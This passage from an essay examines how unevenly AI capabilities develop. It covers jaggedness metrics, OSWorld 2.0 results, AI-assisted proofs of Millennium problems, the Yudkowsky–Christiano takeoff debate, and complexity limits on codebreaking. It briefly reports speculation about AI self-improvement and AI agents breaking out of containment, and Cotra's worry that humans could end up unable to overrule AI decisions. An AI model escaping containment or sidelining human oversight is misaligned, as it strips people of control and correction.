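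Some of these causes are more durable than others. Poor memory is an engineering problem, and solving it might improve many kinds of work at once. Adversaries adapt, so they could reopen a gap each time developers close it. It will still take years to see whether a business strategy works, however capable the model is, although a good enough model might predict the outcome, as experienced managers sometimes do.

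Toner also accepts that AI may automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. But automated researchers would face some of the same obstacles, because they too would need real-world data and a way to tell whether a hard-to-check task had gone well.

### How to measure unevenness

To say whether AI is becoming less uneven, researchers need a measure of it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a preprint from Google DeepMind, propose comparing a model with people on each task and then measuring how much the results vary across tasks. For each task they calculate

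z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, so a z of 1 means that the model is one typical human spread above the average. Morris and colleagues cap z at a chosen limit, such as 3 in either direction, to stop one extreme result from dominating. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's own z values:

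J = √[(1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of 0.

The worked example uses AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on AIME, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a z of 1.99. It scored 41% on the puzzles, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a z of −1.02. Gemini 2.5 Pro's J was therefore 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a z of 2.29 on AIME and 0.47 on the puzzles, and a J of 0.91.

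By this measure Gemini became much less jagged in one generation. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few for a general finding. Both tests also have a maximum score. Full marks would give a z of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, for a J of about 0.47, so J has to fall as models approach the top of both tests. The cap on z can have the same effect on tests with no maximum. A fall in J may therefore mean that the model's weak spots are improving, or only that its strengths exceed what the measure can record.

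By contrast, stronger models' results varied more from question to question on a test without a maximum score. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models to keep proposing ideas for 155 open-ended scientific questions. Each attempt ended when a new idea was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Stronger models produced more ideas on average, but they produced dozens on some questions and very few on others.

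Mathur and colleagues show that the gap between models' best and worst questions grew in absolute terms, which doesn't establish that it grew relative to the average. If a new model tripled the number of ideas on every question, the gap would also triple, even though the relative differences between questions stayed the same. They also found a correlation of 0.76 between models' scores on scientific questions and on general ones, so the two scores share about 58% of their variation (0.76²). This is consistent with both a general ability and considerable differences between models.

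### Users who cannot see the weak spots

The consultants' main difficulty was that they could not tell where GPT-4 would fail. The economist Joshua Gans turned this into a mathematical model. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes four assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
- The correct answer changes along the line as a random walk, so the answer to one task says less about another the farther apart they are.
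- The AI knows the correct answer at points that are scattered at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length.
- Between two known points, the AI makes the best possible estimate, which is to draw a straight line from one answer to the other.

The AI makes no error at a known point and is least reliable halfway between two neighboring known points. For a task at distance d into a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. Averaged across the gap, the expected squared error is X/6.

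Users meet long gaps more often than a simple average would suggest. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the longer spans are less safe. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. For randomly scattered points with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, while the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The user's expected error is therefore (2/λ)/6 = 1/(3λ), twice the error for a gap of average length.

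Let q be the largest expected error at which using the AI is still worthwhile. It is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. A user who can't see the gaps must use the AI for every task or for none, and should use it only if the expected error, 1/(3λ), is no more than q. If λ is 2 and q is 0.1, the expected error is 1/6, or about 0.17, so this user should not use the AI, even though it is reliable enough on tasks near the known points. A user who could see the error on each task would use it for those tasks and do the rest another way. Better warnings about unreliable answers can therefore make a model useful without making it more capable.

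Gans treats scaling up an AI system as adding known points. Doubling their number shrinks the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long spans. Scaling therefore reduces errors but not their relative unevenness. This could explain why users still run into surprising failures after benchmark scores improve.

The result depends on new points landing at random, but developers can look for the largest gaps and fill those first. With the same number of points spaced evenly, the expected error would be 1/(6λ), half as large. However, Gans notes that some regions of real work may have far fewer known points than others, which would keep them hard for longer. His model also implies that absolute errors fall everywhere as λ grows, so unevenness can last forever in relative terms and still stop mattering to a particular user. In the example above,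 doubling λ to 4 cuts the expected error to 0.083, and the user who refused the AI should now rely on it for everything.

### Bottlenecks and what happens when they go

Even a small weakness can prevent AI from taking over a whole job. Mollick's example is Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 of them in two days, work that would normally take people about 12 years. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet an expert still had to deal with them.

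Other bottlenecks lie outside the AI. A model may identify ten times as many promising drugs, but clinical trials still need patients, time and regulatory approval. Better models would do little to speed up some parts of the trial process.

When the bottleneck is a weakness in the AI itself, progress can look slow and then become very fast. Mollick calls such a bottleneck a "reverse salient", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. Language models could already summarise a book and plan a presentation, but they had to make the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, released in late 2025, could draw a complete slide with readable text. This single improvement made many kinds of visual document possible, although people still couldn't edit the images easily.

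Developers have a strong reason to work on whatever limits their products, and Mollick thinks this is why AI improved so quickly at mathematics once it became an obvious weakness. He expects many more such jumps, each leaving further tasks that need people. Developers' incentives provide a clear mechanism for the jumps, but the prediction that people will still be needed rests mainly on what has happened so far, and it would fail if developers eventually ran out of important weaknesses to fix.

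### Tasks that have yielded slowly or in part

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 specialist questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. The best models at the time scored below 10%. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% when it could search the web and run code, so scores with tools aren't comparable to scores without them. Much stronger models have appeared since.

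The exam is weak evidence for a lasting barrier, partly because problems with its answer key make very high scores hard to interpret. The research group FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Part of the gap between models' scores and a perfect score may therefore come from errors in the answer key. The exam also spans many subjects and levels of difficulty, so scores would rise gradually even if models improved steadily.

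*OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark of long computer tasks, is a better test of this view. Its tasks have an average of about 27 checks each, and a model must pass all of them to fully complete a task. The table lists the earlier scores alongside results from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a Chinese computer-use model, and from Steel.dev's leaderboard.

| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Conditions |
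|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Tested by the benchmark's creators |
| Qwen-CUA-Max, August 2026 | 21.2% | 53.3% | Developer's own test |
| Simular Sai, 2026 | 28.25% | 73.0% | Developer's own test; Simular helped create the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | 72.6% | Developer's own test on a subset of tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer's own test with modified tasks and grading |

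If the first and last rows were comparable, full completion would have doubled in about three months. But Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading for its test of Claude Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. Results also depend on the harness. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that can type commands and run scripts, whereas most of the official tests only let the model click and type on the screen, as a human user would.

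The gap between the two scores is large in every row that has both. Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the credit on average on the tasks it failed to complete ((54.8 − 20.6)/79.4). It could often do much of the work, but an employer who needs a correct expense claim may get little value from one that is half right.

The reasons for failure fit the argument about memory and context. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that models were good at individual actions but forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. On the longest tasks, full completion fell almost to zero even where partial credit stayed high.

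Lack of a reward signal can't be the whole explanation, because programs do most of the marking on OSWorld 2.0. In principle, developers could build many similar tasks and train models on them. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that AI is uneven today than that this particular weakness will last.

### People are jagged too

Nobody is equally good at everything, so unevenness alone doesn't set AI apart from people. A brilliant surgeon may be a terrible driver. Morris and colleagues therefore compare models with groups of people. By their definition, a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as the human average isn't jagged. AI is jagged because its pattern is unfamiliar. An employer can guess from long experience that a good accountant can also read a calendar, but has no such experience with a new model.

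A stronger reply, which Mollick attributes to the writer Tomas Pueyo, is that even AI's weakest skill could surpass human ability, because human ability is mostly fixed while AI's is growing rapidly. It would then hardly matter that AI's other skills were further ahead. The Gemini example shows how this could happen. Gemini 3 Pro was still jagged, with a J of 0.91, but it scored above the human average on both tests, while its predecessor had scored below it on one.

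This reply is correct about any fixed task on which AI keeps improving. But it leaves open how long the weakest skills will take to catch up, and Mollick thinks that some, such as permanent learning, may hardly be improving along with the rest. The average person is often the wrong comparison, too. A company deciding whether to replace its accountant will compare the AI with accountants, and an airline needs its software to be far more reliable than a typical person.

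The standard may also change. Narayanan expects employers to redefine jobs around whatever AI can't yet do, so the human part of a job keeps changing. His example is running a company, where success depends on doing better than competitors who have the same AI. Cotra agrees that people would still have a role at first, but says they might end up as managers in name only, approving decisions they could no longer safely overrule.

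## The view that hard-seeming tasks fall in quick succession

Lists of what AI can't do have tended to go out of date quickly, and some forecasters treat this as a rule. They expect AI to succeed at a hard-seeming task soon after the first sign of progress on it, and then to do the same with whichever task people name next. They can agree that AI's abilities are uneven today, but they think a current weakness is a poor guide to next year, because AI often goes from hopeless to excellent at a task in a short time.

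Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for sudden jumps in his 2021 debate with Christiano, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes. The two disagreed about how abruptly AI would transform the world, but several of Yudkowsky's arguments also apply to single tasks. Even Christiano put the chance of a fast transformation at about one in three.

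### Yudkowsky's case for sudden jumps

Yudkowsky accepts that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once somebody has found the right quantity to plot, but he doubts that people can identify that quantity beforehand.

Yudkowsky's main example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In the early 2010s, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs and needed a head start of several stones against professionals. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. Its main components, neural networks and a method of searching through possible moves, had already appeared in published papers. Yudkowsky argues that a modest amount of new technology caused a large jump in playing strength, so a forecaster who tracked the technology would have had little warning. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky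 overestimated the size of the jump.

Yudkowsky also argues that the distance between ordinary and exceptional human ability is short. A dull person and Einstein are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, but they seem far apart because people mostly compare humans with other humans. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The AI takes almost six years to get from 0.1 to 66 and only one more to pass every human, although its growth rate never changes.

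IQ ranks people and has no true zero, so tripling an IQ has no literal meaning. The history of chess is a more serious problem for the argument. A program won a game in a human tournament in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997, so crossing the human range took thirty years. In mathematics, AI went from struggling with grade-school questions to solving famous open problems in about five years. How quickly AI crosses the human range depends on the task and on how fast the technology is improving, even if that range is narrow compared with all possible minds.

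Some processes also change abruptly at a critical point. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor produces on average k neutrons in the next generation. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, practically none are left after 1,000 generations when k is 0.98, but there are about 400 billion when k is 1.02 (1,000 × 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰). A small change in the materials can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows until something stops it.

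Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI systems do AI research. If each improvement helps them find less than one further improvement of the same size, progress fades. If it helps them find more than one, progress accelerates. Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is excellent at it, so growth could become very fast without a sudden jump. The Chicago reactor gives both men some support. Its behaviour changed abruptly, but Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added layers of material and predicted roughly where the chain reaction would start. They could predict this because they knew which quantity to measure and what value it had to reach.

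Christiano had also argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. Yudkowsky answered that it was not selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build a nuclear power plant, which suggests that a small change in design can make many kinds of task possible at once. Astral Codex Ten notes that about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison forced, and analogies of this kind can support almost any conclusion.

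*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* gives a more testable version of the disagreement, which is whether most improvement will come from existing systems moving up their current curves or from new systems on steeper ones. Reasoning models, which have improved more than twice as fast as other models on Epoch's index, are a recent case of a steeper curve. Yudkowsky thought trend lines would miss this kind of change, but no new record was far above the previous one, as Christiano would have expected.

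### Three benchmarks that rose quickly

Results on several benchmarks fit this view well. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that ARC Prize released as a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1.

| Benchmark | First score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Below 5% (March 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 6 |
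| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 |

ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, and AI systems have taken less time to do well on each new test than on the one before. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, took them about five years. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by late July, and the best score roughly doubled to 62.7% in the following six weeks. Both ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from the neutral harness. People can solve every environment, so the benchmark is not yet saturated on that harness.

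The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark, so in June 2026 it corrected the problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Such errors can't explain the low early score, because even if 42% of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect model could have scored 58%.

### The mathematics results of 2026

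Solving an open research problem is stronger evidence of ability than answering a benchmark question, because the benchmark answer is already known and could leak into a model's training data.

The early signs were modest. In December 2025 the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a neighbouring area, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model, and much bigger claims followed within four months of the announcement.

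Many of these claims rest on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean confirms that each step follows from accepted axioms and earlier steps. People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they care about, and that any accompanying paper gives the same argument.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000. On 8 September, OpenAI claimed to have shown that a smooth flow can break down. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, explains that the 166-page solution applies when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, and that the case without a force remained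 open. He puts OpenAI's computing bill at $15 million or more, and adds that the solution built on an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI published a Lean proof along with the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians had learned little from the paper by late September. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a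 rival proof, announced a stronger result.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once (Understanding AI puts the number of results at 706). One of them claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about networks in which each point must get one of k colours, and each link has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If every rule can be obeyed, a colouring that does so is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one point settles the colours of all the points connected to it. The conjecture states that when some rules must be broken and there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where nearly all the rules can be obeyed from one where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.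 Many other results depend on the conjecture, because it implies that the best known approximate methods for a range of optimization problems can't be improved without solving an NP-hard problem.

According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the proof has a Lean certificate, but only some of the other results do. He wrote the day after the release that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture throughout her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and its central construction unlike anything researchers in the field had used. She also thought there was a lot to learn from it. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some papers in OpenAI's release have since been retracted because of mistakes, but doesn't name them. The article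 is a weak source because it repeats a joke about the length of the Riemann proof as fact.

The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. If this Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes below x would never differ from a standard estimate by much more than about √x. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives 78,498 primes below one million and an estimate of 78,627. They differ by 129, while √x is 1,000. The generalized hypothesis is the same claim about the zeros of a family of related functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

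One of OpenAI's October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved both the classical and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. He says that he chose the direction and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code.

The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing version, which makes it less likely that the wrong statement was proved. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that several independently written programs accepted the proof and that Michael Rubinstein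 of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error. The joint certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. The evidence for the generalized hypothesis is Alpöge's own formal proof and checks by other teams, one of which cut the code to about 76,000 lines and called it correct, according to Datta.

Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet. Defector reports that leading mathematicians are starting to make sense of it. The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

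These results surprised most forecasters. Thirty-five days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 just before the news. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

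### Aaronson's complaint about moving tests

After Navier–Stokes, Aaronson complained of a "neverending shell game". He says that when AI does something sceptics had treated as far off, they reply that nobody ever doubted it and name a new achievement that would really change their minds, then another once AI achieves that. He writes that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. He asks people to imagine sending the news of September 2026 back to 2006 and to judge it by the standards they held then.

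The complaint is fair when made against people who predicted failure, were wrong, and were just as confident about their next prediction. But changing a test can be reasonable. Chess turned out not to need general thinking, so people who had used it as a sign of general thinking were right to stop. Defector defends moving the goalposts, arguing that people should adapt as results come in. A sceptic who wants a new test should be able to explain what the old one failed to measure, and ideally should have said so before AI passed it.

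Aaronson's argument is also stronger as evidence that AI has become remarkable than as a basis for predicting what it will do next. He acknowledges that the change is very unevenly distributed and that he still unloads his own dishwasher.

### Do people remember only the hurdles that fell?

The most important objection is selection bias. People remember the hurdles that AI cleared and forget the ones it didn't, so the record looks more impressive than it is. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk posted that the Riemann hypothesis would fall on 21 November, one day after Alpöge's announcement. The same post said that Gödel's theorem would fall the following February. That theorem is already proved, so the post was partly a joke, and people quote it only because one of its dates came true.

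Selection also distorts estimates of how quickly hurdles fall. Suppose 100 hurdles show a first sign of progress on the same day, and the time each takes to fall is spread evenly between zero and ten years. After one year, about ten have fallen, and they took six months on average. Someone who looked only at those ten would conclude that hurdles fall in six months, when the true average is five years. The benchmark table has this weakness, since its three tests were chosen because their scores rose quickly. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose more gradually, and self-driving cars showed impressive early progress long before they were ready for general use.

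OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have a similar problem. The model succeeded on most problems if it tried 1,000, but on fewer than 1% if it tried 100,000. Failures get less attention than successes. Defector mentions that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and didn't succeed.

AI companies may also pick problems that are nearly solved. Martin Hairer, a leading mathematician at EPFL, told NPR that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI's October proof showed that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It relied on methods that Tadeusz Balaban had developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental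 physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. On this explanation, AI supplied much skilled labour on problems where people had already worked out the approach.

People who hold the view reply that the Riemann hypothesis was not chosen afterwards. Yudkowsky calls it the mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and Nick Bostrom used it as an example of an extremely hard task in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It was also not obviously close to being solved. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, and found the full proof far more shocking. (A human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, released an incomplete proof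 of more than 900 pages on the same day, so the problem may have been closer to a solution than most experts thought.)

The Millennium problems as a group are better evidence than any single one, because the Clay institute fixed the list in 2000. Six of the seven were open at the start of 2026. Between 8 September and 20 November, AI systems produced a certified proof of one, solved a version of another, and solved half of a third problem. Six problems are a small sample, all from mathematics, but choosing problems after the fact can't explain this result.

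### Checkable tasks and the timing of announcements

Nearly all the striking cases are tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. A program can score an ARC-AGI puzzle or a FrontierMath answer, and Lean can check a proof. The record therefore supports a narrower rule, that models solve checkable tasks soon after the first sign of progress. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

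Yudkowsky's claim about the Riemann proof is limited in a similar way. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. But he thinks this is enough to be dangerous, because improving AI is itself partly a testable task. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb but shows that the process works. In *AI #197*, thezvi argues more broadly that anyone who lists the only things AI will do is starting from a bad premise, since AI keeps gaining abilities that people had not considered. That is a good reason to distrust confident lists of limits, but it doesn't establish how soon AI will overcome any particular limit.

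Laboratories also decide when to publish, so steady private progress can look sudden to everyone else. Readers of Astral Codex Ten made this point about AlphaGo, whose playing strength may have risen smoothly inside DeepMind before the public saw it play. The same could be true of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which appeared on a single day. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Aaronson is virtually certain that companies are holding back results in cryptography.

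But the available dates suggest that delayed publication explains only part of the speed. The manuscripts Aaronson links to are dated between 23 September and 5 October, though the model may have made some of the discoveries earlier and written them up on those dates. Alpöge gives a clearer timeline, which begins with one of OpenAI's announcements on 6 October and ends with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November, four days before he made it public. If his account is right, the work took about six weeks.

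The second half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, is still unsolved, so it can test this view without being chosen in hindsight. It requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's result on the first half could count as the first sign of progress, so on the quick-succession view a solution should follow soon. But Witten sees no equivalent of Balaban's work on the mass gap for AI to build on. In November 2026 he guessed, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a solution was still pretty far off.

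## The view that some tasks are out of reach in principle

Some people argue that AI will never be able to do certain tasks, however capable it becomes, because those tasks seem to need more computation than any solver could perform. Even a very intelligent machine still has to carry out the steps. The standard example is codebreaking, which means recovering a secret message or key from encrypted data.

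Codebreaking is a good test of this view because answers are easy to check. Anyone who guesses a key can try it and see whether readable text comes out. If AI soon mastered every task with checkable answers, it would soon break codes too. People who believe in limits expect well-designed ciphers to stay secure, because an answer that is quick to check may still be slow to find.

### How the cost of a problem grows

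Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and other resources a problem requires. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that efficiency matters even to philosophical questions, such as whether machines can think, and that it isn't enough to know that a computer can eventually solve a problem.

Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of items to sort or the number of digits in a key. The running time is polynomial if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. The table shows how long a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take.

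| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.13 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps much less when the number of steps in a task grows exponentially with its size, n. In the same amount of time, a computer eight times as fast could double n if the task takes n³ steps, but could add only three to n if it takes 2ⁿ steps.

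P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the set of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Suppose a traveller has 100 items and wants to know whether some selection weighs at most 20 kilograms and is worth at least $500. Checking a selection only takes some addition, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as everything else in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

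Nobody has proved whether P and NP are different. Most computer scientists believe they are, because decades of searching have produced no efficient method for any NP-complete problem.

### What a cipher needs

A problem belongs to P only if some method solves every instance in polynomial time. If P and NP differ, NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case, meaning that every method is slow or wrong on some instances, but those instances might be rare. Impagliazzo points out in his 1995 survey, *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, that one NP-complete problem may be easy on most instances people meet in practice while another is not.

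Average-case hardness is the difficulty of typical instances, so it depends on how the instances are chosen. Ciphers need this stronger property, because a cipher that was unbreakable for one key in a million and easy to break for the rest would be useless.

The people who use a cipher also need to know the answer to the hard problem, or they couldn't read their own messages. So they need a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying prime numbers is the usual candidate. Multiplying 2,003 by 3,001 to get 6,011,003 takes a moment, but finding the two factors from the product takes much longer by hand, and with numbers of several hundred digits no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough to be practical.

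A lecture from the University of Amsterdam defines a function f as one-way if it is easy to compute but every efficient program, given f(x) for a random n-bit input x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Negligible means that the chance eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c as n grows, so a polynomial number of repeated attempts wouldn't help much.

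No one-way function could exist if P equalled NP, as Kabanets and Andrews (2011) explain in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*. A one-way function f is easy to calculate by definition, so a computer can easily check whether x is the right input for a given output. If P equalled NP, every solution that is easy to check would also be easy to find, so a computer could easily find x as well.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

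The reverse doesn't follow, because P and NP could differ even if no one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo describes five worlds that are consistent with what mathematicians could prove in 1995. In each, a schoolteacher wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer.

| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do | Cryptography |
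|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly equivalent | Nothing, because Gauss can turn the method for checking answers into a method for finding them | Almost none |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Perhaps spend a week finding a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Defeat Gauss, but only with problems that the teacher can't solve either | Almost none |
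| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Defeat Gauss and present the answer | Digital signatures, and codes between people who already share a secret |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Agree on a problem and its answer with a favourite pupil while Gauss listens | Codes between strangers as well |

Online shopping depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a channel that anyone can overhear.

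A proof that P and NP differ would rule out only Algorithmica. Cryptography would still fail in Heuristica and Pessiland, so users of a cipher rely on a stronger and less certain belief than P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, because nobody had broken RSA, a public-key system that depends on the difficulty of factoring. But he called public-key cryptography "fragile at best". He saw no theoretical reason why factoring should be hard. He noted that confidence in its difficulty came from about twenty years of failure to find a good method, and that the methods had improved greatly during that time.

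His worlds also connect codebreaking with AI. In Algorithmica, a computer could prove any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write out the proof, and could learn a task by finding the simplest program that matches an expert's examples. Even in Pessiland, a computer could learn to imitate an unknown program by watching its inputs and outputs. Secrets are safe only in worlds where some patterns are too hard to learn, so if secure ciphers exist, there is a limit to what machine learning can do.

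### The arithmetic of brute force

Bits of security are the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations that the best known attack needs. If an attacker can do no better than try every key, a 128-bit key has 128 bits of security and 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. On average, the attacker would find the right one after trying about half of them.

Suppose an AI designs a machine that searches a million times faster. A million is about 2²⁰, so the search would take about as long as 2¹⁰⁸ trials did on the old machine, as if the key were 20 bits shorter. If the old machine tried a trillion keys a second, the new one would still need about 11 trillion years to try every key, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Another millionfold improvement would cut the time to about 11 million years, equivalent to searching for a key of about 88 bits on the old machine.

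The defender's work grows much more slowly than the attacker's. Each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work, so moving from 128 to 256 bits multiplies it by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In the widely used cipher AES, the same change takes only about 40% more computation for each block of data. This imbalance is the best argument for a limit that intelligence can't overcome. A defender with a cheap computer can protect data from an attacker with vastly more resources, as long as the attacker has to search through the possible keys.

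The calculation holds only if there is no shortcut. A method that needed only the square root of the work would remove 64 of the 128 bits, far more than the millionfold gain in speed would. Shortcuts for factoring are already known, so a 2,048-bit RSA key provides only about 112 bits of security.

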